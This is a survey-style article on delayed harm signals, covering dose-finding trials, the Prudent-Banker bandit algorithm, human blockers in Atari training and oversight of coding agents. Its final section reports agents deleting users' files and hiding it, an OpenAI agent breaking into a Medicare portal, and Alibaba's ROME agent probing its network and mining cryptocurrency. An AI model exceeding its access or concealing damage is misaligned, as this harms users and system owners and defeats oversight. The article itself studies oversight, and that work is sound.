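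In another scenario, the first-cycle risk jumped from 5% at the third dose to 80% at the fourth. The three table-based designs correctly chose the third dose in 83% to 93% of trials, more often than the model-based designs, whose smooth curves did not fit the jump. But most designs still gave the third and fourth doses to similar numbers of patients, so a good final recommendation did not mean that patients in the trial had been safe. Results improved when Barnett and colleagues added the stopping rules that real trials use and a rule that bans a dose after too many first-cycle toxicities, such as three in the first three patients.

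The table gives results with those rules in place. The average length covers the four main scenarios. The next two columns show how often each design stopped for safety by mistake, when the lowest dose was exactly on target, and correctly, when every dose was too toxic. Everyone treated in the second case received an unsafe dose.

| Design | Average length (weeks) | Stopped when the lowest dose was on target | Stopped when every dose was unsafe | Patients treated when every dose was unsafe |
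|---|---|---|---|---|
| TITE-CRM, original | 45 | 42% | 63% | 11 |
| TITE-CRM, two parameters | 39 | 50% | 73% | 8 |
| Separate risk for each cycle | 46 | 11% | 29% | 14 |
| Severity grades | 41 | 26% | 50% | 14 |
| Total toxicity score | 29 | 25% | 72% | 8 |
| TITE-BOIN | 38 | 28% | 48% | 13 |
| TITE-mTPI2 | 57 | 30% | 51% | 10 |
| Rolling mTPI2 | 63 | 32% | 53% | 9 |

If we count a stop for safety as an alarm, the two-parameter TITE-CRM had a false-negative rate of 27% and a false-positive rate of 50%. The design that estimates each cycle separately had rates of 71% and 11%. The design that uses the total toxicity score often stopped too soon and recommended too low a dose when the right dose was high, even though it looks best in the table.

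Barnett and colleagues rated the design with a separate risk for each cycle best overall, despite its poor record when every dose was unsafe. They rated the two-parameter TITE-CRM second and considered it more balanced. They acknowledge that their simulated patients fit the first design's assumptions more closely. For a team mainly worried about overdosing, the two-parameter TITE-CRM looks like the better choice because it treated fewer patients at unsafe doses and finished sooner.

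The simulations probably make late toxicity look easier to handle than it is. Barnett and colleagues assumed that the risk fell by two-thirds with each cycle. At the target dose, 30% of patients have a toxicity in the first cycle, 7% in the second and about 2% in the third, so more than three-quarters of toxicities come in the first cycle. In the 36 real trials, fewer than half came that early. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the real trials counted all severe toxicities and some patients stayed in treatment longer. But the simulations did not test harm concentrated at the end, which is when equal weights are most dangerous. Barnett and colleagues suggest varying the timing in future work.

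### What trials use

Yin and colleagues found 141 trials published up to March 2023, nearly all in cancer, that used a design for pending outcomes. Of these, 61 used TITE-CRM and 76 used a simpler method called the rolling six. The rolling six allows up to six patients at a dose and sets the next patient's dose by counting how many have had a toxicity, how many have finished without one and how many are still being followed. It needs no curve or weights, but nearly all the trials that used it looked for toxicity only in the first treatment cycle. The TITE-CRM trials typically followed patients for 12 weeks, and one followed them for two years.

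According to van Werkhoven and colleagues, TITE-CRM identified the right dose more accurately in a comparison of the two methods, without exposing more patients to toxic doses. But TITE-CRM also takes much more work. A team designing its first such trial needs several months of statisticians' and doctors' time, often before it has any funding, and someone has to update the model whenever a patient joins.

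Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, counted 115 papers published by September 2025 that proposed new designs for late toxicity. Some designs give partial weight to patients who are still being observed, as TITE-CRM does. Others treat pending outcomes as missing data and estimate them. Project Optimus, which the US Food and Drug Administration began in 2021, has increased demand for such methods by asking developers to consider late and milder side effects when they choose a dose. Yet Yin and colleagues found only six designs in use, three of them in one or two trials each.

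Published trials also provide little evidence about whether the weights were right. More than half of the TITE-CRM trials assumed that toxicity was equally likely at any time, and only 15% reported using other weights. Only five of the 61 trials gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the final analysis. Most did not report when the toxicities occurred, which later investigators would need to know to choose better weights.

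## A trusted baseline when feedback is late

Investigators can pause a drug trial until patients finish their follow-up. A lender or an online service usually has to keep acting, but it can use a baseline policy while outcomes are pending. It then needs a rule for when the evidence justifies trying something else. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proposes an algorithm for this and proves limits on how much it can lose, even when feedback is very late.

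### Choosing repeatedly from the same options

The algorithm is for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options. For example, a lender might choose each day among several rules for approving loans. In round t, every option has a loss between 0 and 1. The learner sees only the loss of the option it picked, at the end of round t + dₜ, where dₜ is the delay. The loss is both the harm signal and the measure of performance.

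The proofs hold even if an opponent chooses all the losses and delays before the first round. So an option that has done well for months may turn bad, and the delays need not follow any pattern.

The total delay D is the sum of the delays over all T rounds. If each of 10,000 rounds has a delay of 100, D is 1,000,000. Hu and colleagues set two goals:

- Regret against the best single option, chosen with hindsight, should grow no faster than about √T + √D.
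- Regret against the baseline policy should stay almost constant, however long the run.

### Losses that have happened but not arrived

Suppose a lender's baseline loses 0.5 per round and a new rule loses 0.9. If feedback arrives 100 rounds late, a lender who switched to the new rule would lose 40 units more than the baseline before seeing the first result. Hu and colleagues use the term "hidden debt" for losses that the learner has incurred but can't yet see.

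Pending outcomes also distort the comparison between options. Suppose the baseline is 30 units behind another option in the results so far, with 100 outcomes pending. If each pending outcome could shift the comparison by one unit, the baseline might be 70 units ahead. TITE-CRM gives partial weight to incomplete follow-up, but Prudent-Banker leaves pending outcomes out of the comparison and requires a larger gap before it explores more.

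### Exploring more after beating the baseline

In each round, Prudent-Banker picks an option at random with probabilities

xₜ = α·x̂ₜ + (1 − α)·xᶜ

where xᶜ is the baseline's list of probabilities, x̂ₜ is the list from a learning algorithm, and α is the learning algorithm's share. The learning algorithm is an existing method for late feedback called Banker-OMD. It moves probability towards options with low losses, and when too few outcomes have arrived to support a decision, it makes up the difference by weighting all options equally. Its expected regret against any option, or any fixed mixture of options, stays below a known bound R.

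Suppose R is 64 and feedback is immediate. Prudent-Banker begins with α = 1/64. The learning algorithm can do at most 64 units worse than the baseline, so the mixture can do at most 1 unit worse. Now suppose the results show the baseline trailing some option by more than 2R, or 128 units. The learning algorithm is within 64 units of that option, so it must have beaten the baseline by at least 64. The mixture has therefore gained at least 1 unit on the baseline, and α can double.

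| Phase | Share α | Most the mixture can lose to the baseline in this phase | Least it gained in earlier phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/32 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 64 | 63 |

At every stage, the possible loss exceeds the earlier gains by only 1 unit. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) uses this approach for immediate feedback, and its main theorem limits regret against the baseline to 1.

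When feedback is late, pending outcomes could reverse the result of the test. Hu and colleagues therefore raise the threshold from 2R to 2R + ξ, with

ξ = (√(8D̂ + 1) − 1) / δ

where D̂ is the current estimate of the total delay and δ is the smallest probability with which the baseline picks any option.

The formula comes from counting how many outcomes could be pending. If m outcomes are pending at once, the newest has a delay of at least one round, the next newest at least two, and so on, so the delays add up to at least m(m + 1)/2. Each pending outcome can shift the comparison by at most 2/δ. This can be large because the algorithm divides each observed loss by the probability of picking that option. A loss of 0.5 on an option that it picks 1% of the time counts as 50, to make up for the rounds when it didn't see that option's loss.

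If every delay is 100 rounds, only 100 outcomes are pending at a time. But a total delay of 1,000,000 could leave 1,413 outcomes pending at once if the long delays were clustered, and ξ allows for that. The extra margin is therefore about 14 times what steady delays would require.

Prudent-Banker restarts in two situations. One is after a successful test, when it performs a "soft restart": it doubles α, resets the learning algorithm to equal probabilities and begins a new comparison.

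The total delay isn't known in advance. If the algorithm allowed for every outcome arriving only at the end, the extra margin would grow in proportion to T and it would hardly ever explore. It therefore starts with an estimate, D̂, of 1. Whenever the delays add up to more than D̂, it performs a "hard restart", in which it raises D̂ to cover them, recalculates R, discards the current comparison and returns to a small α.

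### How much the guarantees allow

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues give the regret against the baseline as O(1), a constant, but their detailed theorem gives O(log D), where D is the total delay. The logarithm comes from the hard restarts, because each stretch between them can add 1 unit of regret, and there can be about log₂D stretches. For a total delay of 1,000,000, the proof bounds the regret at 21 units. A thousandfold increase in total delay adds only about 10 more, so the discrepancy matters little in practice, but the guarantee depends on delay.

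Regret against the best option grows roughly as

(√T + √D) / √δ

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 rounds and a delay of 100 each, √T is 100 and √D is 1,000, so delay accounts for about nine-tenths of the total. If δ is 0.01, dividing by √δ turns 1,100 into 11,000. The learner can't lose more than 10,000 units in 10,000 rounds, so the bound has no force yet. Over 1,000,000 rounds with the same delay, it becomes 110,000, or 0.11 per round.

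The constants in the proof's formula for R make the problem much worse. In the most favourable case, with two options and a baseline that picks each half the time, R is about 43,700 for the 10,000-round example. The baseline would have to trail another option by more than 87,000 units to pass the test, which is impossible in 10,000 rounds. Earlier in the run, the estimated delay and the threshold are lower, but too few outcomes have arrived to reach even that lower threshold. The algorithm would therefore follow the baseline almost exactly throughout.

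Suppose one of the two options always loses 1 and the other always loses 0, so the baseline loses half a unit more per round than the better option. With a delay of 100, Prudent-Banker would need more than 5 million rounds before it first increased its exploration. A person would see the difference within a few rounds of the results arriving. The guarantee against the baseline holds in the meantime, largely because the algorithm does almost nothing except follow the baseline.

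### The price of safety

Hu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which limits what any algorithm can achieve if it must stay close to the baseline. They compare two worlds that differ in only one option. That option's average loss per round is slightly above 0.5 in one world and slightly below 0.5 in the other. Every other option loses 0.5 per round in both worlds.

A learner that tries this option often will fall behind the baseline in the first world, but one that tries it rarely will be slow to discover its advantage in the second and will fall behind the best option. Delay makes the two worlds harder to tell apart because the learner has to make a batch of choices before it sees any of their outcomes.

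When feedback isn't delayed, this argument shows that regret against the best option must grow at least as fast as √(T/δ). Staying safe adds this regret because a baseline that rarely tries some options leaves little room to learn about them. Prudent-Banker matches that rate apart from logarithmic factors, whereas the bound in *Best of Both Worlds* was √T/δ. With δ = 0.01, the factor on √T is 10 in the newer bound and 100 in the older one.

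For late feedback, Hu and colleagues conclude that a penalty of √(D/δ) is also unavoidable, but their theorem supports this only for very short delays. The theorem's lower bound depends on √(V/(Lδ)), where V is the sum of the squared batch lengths and L is the length of the first batch. No later batch is longer than the first, so V/L cannot exceed T. In the example with delays of 100, there are 100 batches of 100 choices, so V is 1,000,000 and V/L is 10,000. The square root of V/L is therefore 100, which equals √T and is a tenth of √D.

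Earlier research had shown that regret must grow with √D even for learners that don't have to stay close to a baseline. It is still unknown whether staying close to one multiplies this regret from delay by 1/√δ when delays are long.

### Experiments with very little delay

Hu and colleagues tested Prudent-Banker on simulated losses over 50,000 rounds with 100 options. The average loss of each option changed 499 times. They compared Prudent-Banker with the algorithms Conservative-UCB and Safe-EXP3-IX, which also use a baseline but make no special allowance for pending outcomes.

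Only 3% of outcomes were late. The total delay D was 1,545 rounds when each late outcome arrived one round late, and 3,927 in the setting with the most delay, so the average delay per outcome was less than a tenth of a round. √D was at most about 63, compared with about 224 for √T, so the experiments barely tested the long delays that motivated the algorithm.

Prudent-Banker's α rose to 1 and stayed there when feedback was not delayed, but with delays it repeatedly rose and then dropped back after hard restarts. Prudent-Banker lost less than Safe-EXP3-IX in all three delay settings, but more than Conservative-UCB in the two settings where Hu and colleagues describe that comparison. It was mostly behind its own baseline with one-round delays and mostly ahead of it in a setting with occasional longer delays.

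The baseline was unusually good because Hu and colleagues looked through all the losses in advance to find the best single option, then built a baseline that picked it 90.1% of the time. They also gave Conservative-UCB this option as its default, and acknowledge that this favoured the algorithm. A real designer would have to choose a baseline without seeing future losses.

The algorithm in these experiments must also have used a lower threshold than the one in the proof. With 100 options, a δ of 0.001 and 50,000 rounds, the proof's threshold starts at about 94,000, but the baseline's measured disadvantage can't exceed about 50,000 in the first phase, so α could never have risen. The algorithm that performed well is therefore less cautious than the one with the guarantee, as is also true of most versions of SafeOpt, which use a fixed β.

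### Options that nobody should try

The baseline must pick every option with a probability of at least δ. A hospital that always gives the standard treatment therefore doesn't have a valid baseline for this algorithm. It would have to randomize, sometimes giving each of the other treatments. With δ = 0.001 and 10,000 patients, the baseline would give every treatment to at least ten people on average.

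In 2015, Lattimore proved that a learner whose regret against one fixed option stays constant must, in the worst case, have regret against some other option that grows in proportion to T. To stay that close to one option, the learner has to pick it almost every time, so it can't find out when another becomes better. The baseline is required to try every option because this provides the missing information without adding to regret.

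But those trials still cause harm. In the experiments, the baseline picked something other than its preferred option in 9.9% of rounds. If each such choice caused an extra 0.5 units of harm, the total would be about 2,475 units over the run, and none of it would count as regret against the baseline. Reducing δ would reduce the number of bad trials but slow learning, and no positive δ is acceptable for an option that might kill someone. The designer has to remove such options from the list beforehand, using knowledge the algorithm can't supply.

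A related problem is that every loss must lie between 0 and 1. If the worst possible outcome is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary one, an ordinary loss has to count as 0.001, and an allowance of 21 units could mean 21 of the worst outcomes. The guarantee also applies to the expected total, so gains in early rounds can offset losses in later ones. That may be acceptable to a lender, but patients harmed in a later phase don't benefit from earlier patients' good results.

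The delays can be any length, but they can't depend on which option the learner picks, because the opponent in Hu and colleagues' model sets a single delay for each round. The proof therefore doesn't cover a drug trial in which one treatment might cause harm within hours and another only after three months. It also assumes that the learner knows which outcomes are pending. If harm could go unreported forever, the learner couldn't tell a harmless choice from a harmful one whose signal never comes.

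### Controlling how often harm happens

Delay is much less costly if the goal is only to limit the long-run rate of harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, analyse a rule that adjusts a system's level of caution after each observed loss:

new caution = old caution + η × (loss − target)

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5%, a violation with a loss of 1 raises caution by 19 times as much as a harmless action lowers it. Once caution is high enough, the system always takes a baseline action, which Overman and Bayati assume has no loss at all.

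If no single delay is longer than d rounds, late feedback adds at most d/n to the bound on the average loss over n rounds. With a maximum delay of 100 rounds, that is at most one percentage point over 10,000 rounds, or 100 extra violations. This bound depends on the longest delay, whereas Hu and colleagues' bound depends on the sum of all delays. This bound is also easier to satisfy, because the system may keep causing harm at the target rate and doesn't have to find the best option. Taking the baseline action doesn't require trying anything dangerous.

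Noise can be more harmful than delay. If errors in the harm signal average out to zero, their effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds. For errors with a typical size of 0.5, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 1.2 percentage points after 10,000 rounds and about 0.12 after a million. But the effect of errors that consistently point the same way may never fade. A monitor that misses half of all violations would show a rate of 5% when the true rate was 10%, so the rule would not become more cautious.

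False alarms have the opposite effect. If an alarm flags 5% of harmless actions, those false alarms alone would use up a 5% target, leaving the system almost no room to take any action other than the baseline.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Machines that act on old measurements

In a bandit problem, switching to the baseline immediately stops further extra loss, because a choice doesn't affect the losses in later rounds. With a moving machine, earlier actions still have effects after the switch, and late measurements may not show how close the machine is to danger.

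Engineers often use a safety filter, a program that checks each action a learner proposes and changes it as little as possible to keep the machine within its limits. Alves Neto warns that delay can undermine the filter's guarantee, because the filter may check an action against an old position. If a drone is flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second and its measurements are 0.3 seconds old, it is 3 metres closer to the wall than the filter's data indicate.

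When delays are long but predictable, a model can estimate the machine's current state from the last measurement and the commands sent since. For irregular delays, Alves Neto recommends training the learner under many different delays and giving it a memory of past measurements. For safety-critical systems, he also recommends explicit safety constraints or a filter, and calls backup controllers with proven stability a promising direction. Most of the methods in the survey still have only experimental support, and guarantees for variable delays remain an open problem.

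A backup controller also has to take over in time. If the drone is already too close to the wall to stop, even a controller that would have flown safely from the starting point can't prevent a crash.

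## A person who blocks dangerous moves in Atari games

A backup controller may take over too late, whereas pre-screening can stop a harmful action before it begins if the danger is visible by then. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran the founding experiment on pre-screening by a person. They wanted a learner to master a task without causing a single catastrophe, and tried the idea on Atari video games, then a common test for reinforcement learning.

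They defined a catastrophic action as one that the person overseeing the learner considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car learning to drive may go too slowly, for example, but it may not hit a pedestrian. The person's decisions define harm, so nobody has to write a formula for it.

### From a person to a classifier

The scheme works as follows.

1. The agent proposes a move. The person looks at the current frame of the game and at the proposed move.
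2. If the move is acceptable, the game carries it out. If it is catastrophic, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one.
3. After a block, the agent receives a penalty in place of the usual reward.
4. The computer stores every frame and proposed move, along with whether the person blocked it.
5. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers pause the game and use these records to train a classifier, called the Blocker, to make the same decisions.
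6. The Blocker replaces the person and checks every move from then on.

The penalty serves as a harm signal, so the agent can learn that a move is bad without causing the damage. This is possible because the person already knows what the move would do.

Two of the researchers watched the game, which was slowed down so that they could keep up. The game then ran at normal speed under the Blocker for 12 to 24 hours.

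The Blocker gives each proposed move a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous moves through but blocks more harmless ones. The same trade-off arises when people or classifiers screen coding agents' commands. Saunders and colleagues put safety first by starting with a threshold low enough to block many harmless moves, then raising it until the agent had enough freedom to learn the game.

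### Results in three games

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | What happened after a block | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | The agent made the same move without firing | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | The agent had to choose again | 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

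The rule in Pong was artificial, because the bottom of the screen is harmless in the normal game. The agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but with oversight the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues attached it to agents with other designs, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

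Road Runner was harder because the agent could die in more varied ways. The death rate eventually fell fiftyfold to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames. An early version of the classifier misjudged situations that the agent reached later in training, and deaths averaged 0.002 per frame. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the classifier's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which lowered the rate to 0.0001.

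The original hours of watching therefore cut the death rate by a factor of 2.5, and the 20 minutes of corrections cut it by a further factor of 20. A classifier that imitates a person also learns that person's mistakes, so checking old labels can be a better use of time than collecting new ones.

### Why a penalty was not enough

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents whose catastrophic moves a person blocked only at first. After that, the agents were free to make those moves but received a penalty for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so nothing it gained from a catastrophe could make up for the penalty. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped completely.

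One possible reason was that the Pong agent picked its moves at random according to a list of probabilities, so it would occasionally pick a bad one by chance. Another was that the agent forgot what it had learned. To find out which was responsible, the researchers counted the catastrophic moves that an agent protected by the Blocker attempted. They did this with learning switched on and off, and with the agent either picking at random or always taking its most probable move.

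| How the agent chose its moves | Attempts per episode, learning on | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

With learning on, always taking the most probable move raised the attempts from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13. It would have reduced them if chance had been the main cause. Switching learning off reduced the attempts whether or not the agent always took the most probable move. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%. The zero in the table may therefore depend partly on when the researchers froze the agent, because an agent frozen at a bad moment would presumably keep making the same mistake.

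In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had already described how this forgetting happens. A neural network uses the same internal numbers, called weights, for all situations, and each round of training adjusts them to fit a sample of experience. Many agents draw that sample from a store of recent steps. Suppose the store holds a million steps and the agent causes a catastrophe once in every 10,000, so that the store contains about 100 examples of what to avoid. If the agent learns to avoid catastrophes for the next million steps, the store will no longer contain any. Further training can then change how the agent rates the dangerous move, and nothing corrects the change until the agent tries the move again. Keeping all past experience only slows the forgetting, because catastrophes become an ever smaller share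 of the sample.

The simplest example is a player on a hill who earns more the higher they stand, but dies by stepping over the top. The agent soon learned to turn back in time. With more training, it began to move uphill wherever it was, and stepped over the top.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is likely within the next few steps. When one is likely, the method subtracts a penalty from the agent's expected reward. It keeps the second network's examples of danger permanently, and they make up half of every training sample. On the hill, all the agents with this addition stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, they scored more points but died about as often as agents without it. The method also needs real catastrophes to learn from, whereas a person can supply the examples by blocking dangerous moves.

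A simpler remedy is to record each catastrophic mistake and block the agent from repeating it. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) does this with a table of situations and the actions that were catastrophic in them. Ten agents that shared one table learned the best policy about ten times as fast as agents with separate tables. But each mistake still has to happen once, and the table helps only if exactly the same situation comes up again, which never happens to a car on a real road.

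Forgetting is still a problem for newer methods. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots under safety limits while changing the conditions, for example by removing a robot's leg and later restoring it. The existing methods they tested generally failed to stay within the limits and remember earlier conditions at the same time. Discouraging changes to the weights that had mattered most in earlier conditions helped only partly.

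The Blocker avoids this problem because its training ends before it takes over, so the agent's later experience can't alter it. The Blocker has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning, even if the agent behaves well.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time the person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so

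0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low because an untrained agent often tried to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with an agent at that stage, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching, or roughly 330 eight-hour shifts. Screening a safer agent takes more of the person's time because nearly all of it is spent approving harmless moves.

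Penalties can make useful examples scarce even with a new agent. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to its first blocked moves by staying left of the leftmost barrier, where it could fire freely. The person would have needed an estimated 70 hours to see it shoot at the other two barriers. The researchers solved this by starting some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

Saunders and colleagues had no such shortcut for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off ledges. An agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. They estimated that a person would have to watch for a year or more. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, watching 100 million frames would take about two and a half years without a break.

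The formula counts only the examples needed to train the classifier, and showing that the classifier is reliable takes more. By the rule of three, a classifier that catches all of 120 new catastrophic moves could still have a false-negative rate as high as 2.5%. To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, it would have to catch all of 3,000 such moves. Finding and labelling that many would take about 110 hours at the rate they occurred early in Pong training, and more than seven years once the agent rarely attempted them.

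Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the labour. The classifier could learn from fewer examples, or from explanations of why a move is dangerous. An agent could seek out danger early on, while the person is there to block it, which would lower ρ. The person could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar territory, but then the rule for calling them back must not miss any new danger.

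### When the last moment is too late

For all three games, Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that the person could prevent just before they happened, which they call "locally avoidable". In Pong, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up, so the person needed no skill at the game to keep it out. Preventing the agent from losing a point would have been much harder, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past.

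The same limit applies to most delayed harm. A doctor who watched every infusion in the TGN1412 trial, ready to stop the next one, would have seen nothing wrong for the first 50 minutes. A loan officer can refuse any loan, but the application doesn't show whether this borrower will default. Reacting quickly doesn't help in these cases, so the screener has to predict the harm from knowledge of drugs or borrowers.

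Delay also makes it harder to label the right action. Shperberg and colleagues give the example of a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and the last state is a disaster. The mistake was entering the chain. A person who blocks only the final step has no safe move to replace it with, and a classifier trained on that decision learns to block actions too late. The researchers suggest that experts could trace the cause afterwards, as aviation investigators do, or that a simulator could be run backwards from the disaster.

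Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, tested how well a short look ahead can keep an agent from breaking safety rules. They wrote 43 rules for about 30 Atari games. Some were "shallow", meaning the agent could always avoid breaking the rule by changing its actions within the ten frames before a violation. In Assault, for example, the player's gun overheats if it fires too often, and holding fire at the last moment prevents this. In Bowling, by contrast, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins.

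Their program used the game's own software to try out possible sequences of moves, and blocked any move that couldn't lead to a safe sequence. Looking three steps ahead fixed all the violations they considered simple. But with a five-step look-ahead, one of the strongest agents still broke 21 of the 43 rules in every test game. With 18 possible moves per step, there can be 1.9 million sequences of five moves and 3.6 trillion of ten, so searching hundreds of frames ahead isn't feasible. The program also had a perfect simulator, which designers don't have in the real world.

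Similar limits appear when an agent has to recognize danger for itself. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested agents on levels they hadn't seen before. In a small grid where a wrong step led straight into lava, a trained blocker reduced catastrophes, although it sometimes blocked so much that the agent couldn't finish. In a version of CoinRun with lava pits, a bad jump doomed the agent a few steps before it landed, and combining the votes of five agents made little difference. A measure based on the five agents' predictions and how much they disagreed could help decide when to call a person, but it worked much better one step before the catastrophe, when the agent would often already be in mid-air, than ten steps before.

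An earlier warning can help if the danger builds gradually. Lipton and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. When their danger network reacted only in the last five moves before the pole fell, the agent had no time to recover, and some runs kept failing. So they trained the network to predict danger 20 moves ahead. In the more successful runs, it often gave probabilities of 10% to 50%, which may have helped the agent distinguish mild danger from certain failure.

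### Better classifiers and fewer interruptions

In the first direct follow-up, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues tried to get more from each hour of watching. Their agent learned to predict the results of its moves and planned with those predictions, and they expected its behaviour to give the blocker better examples. In a game about crossing an island without falling into the water, a person labelled up to 1,000 steps before the blocker took over.

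| Agent | Bad moves the blocker caught in a test | Catastrophes in training, no blocker | Catastrophes in training, with blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 188 | 157 |
| With planning | 100% | 100 | 22 |

The planning agent was safer than the ordinary agent even without a blocker, and the blocker prevented a larger share of its catastrophes (78% compared with 16%). A blocker trained on the same number of steps had missed nothing in the test, but the planning agent still had 22 catastrophes in training, so a perfect test result doesn't guarantee safety during training.

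Asking for fewer judgements also saves labour. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator looks at recorded runs between rounds of training and marks whole stretches as safe or unsafe. The program shows the evaluator only runs with enough unfamiliar states, so queries become rarer as the agent's behaviour settles. In one comparison, this method used about 1,950 queries and did better than other ways of choosing a similar number of queries.

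The program at first treats every step in an unsafe stretch as suspect. It later clears harmless steps that also appear in enough safe stretches, but some harmless steps remain suspect, which makes the agent too cautious. In the hardest tasks, Chirra and colleagues had to go back to judging single steps. Their evaluator was a program with access to the true costs, so the test did not include human error. The larger difference from the Atari scheme is that the evaluator judges behaviour after the run. This reduces later harm but does not block harmful actions as they happen, so the method mainly suits training in a simulator or judging imagined behaviour.

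Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, kept the interventions live but freed the expert from watching constantly. The expert oversees an initial set of runs and takes control when necessary. From these runs, the agent learns to predict when the expert would step in, and then asks for help only when the prediction is high enough. Training also passes each warning back to the steps that led up to it, so the agent can ask for help before it makes the mistake.

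In a driving simulator, this method recognized the danger when a car in front suddenly turned, while a rule based on the agent's uncertainty did not. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement in the expert's workload and in learning efficiency over an earlier uncertainty-based method. But the expert no longer sees every move. If the agent fails to ask before a dangerous move, nobody can block it, so a missed request is as serious as a false negative by the Blocker.

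The latest work has moved to real robots, where the main problem is often that the robot gets stuck. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a memory module. Their system estimates how close the robot is to finishing. When progress stalls for several steps, it finds a similar situation in its records and steers the arm towards a state from which an earlier attempt made progress. The share of steps in which a person had to intervene fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

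These savings don't carry over directly to preventing catastrophes. A system that looks for stalled progress wouldn't detect a robot making rapid progress towards a harmful result. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further by letting a learned agent decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, but it keeps human takeover as a safety backstop.

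## Permission prompts for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands and use the internet. A developer describes a task, and the agent works through it in steps, sometimes hundreds. Many coding agents ask the developer for permission before any step that could do damage. This is pre-screening, as in the Atari experiment. The researchers in that experiment slowed the game down so they could keep up, whereas a developer has to answer the prompts in the middle of other work.

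### Damage that surfaces late

A coding agent usually has the same access to the computer as the developer, so it can delete, overwrite or publish whatever the developer can. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the 207 reports that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home folder, which the same symbol stands for. In the reports with information on whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

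Most users noticed the harm at once, but 10% found out later and 8% never did. Users cannot rely on the agent's own account to warn them, because in 68% of the reports that described its reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Deleted code can also go unnoticed when the error messages disappear with it. These reports probably understate how often people discover harm late, because they can report only what they have found.

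On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's staff first saw the email the next day.

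The public learned of the breach later that month. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. OpenAI's logs presumably contained evidence of the breach from the first day, but that evidence could not serve as a harm signal until someone looked for it.

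Alibaba's researchers got a faster warning while training a coding agent called ROME. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), a network firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had probed the internal network, opened a connection to an outside machine and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, none of which its tasks required.

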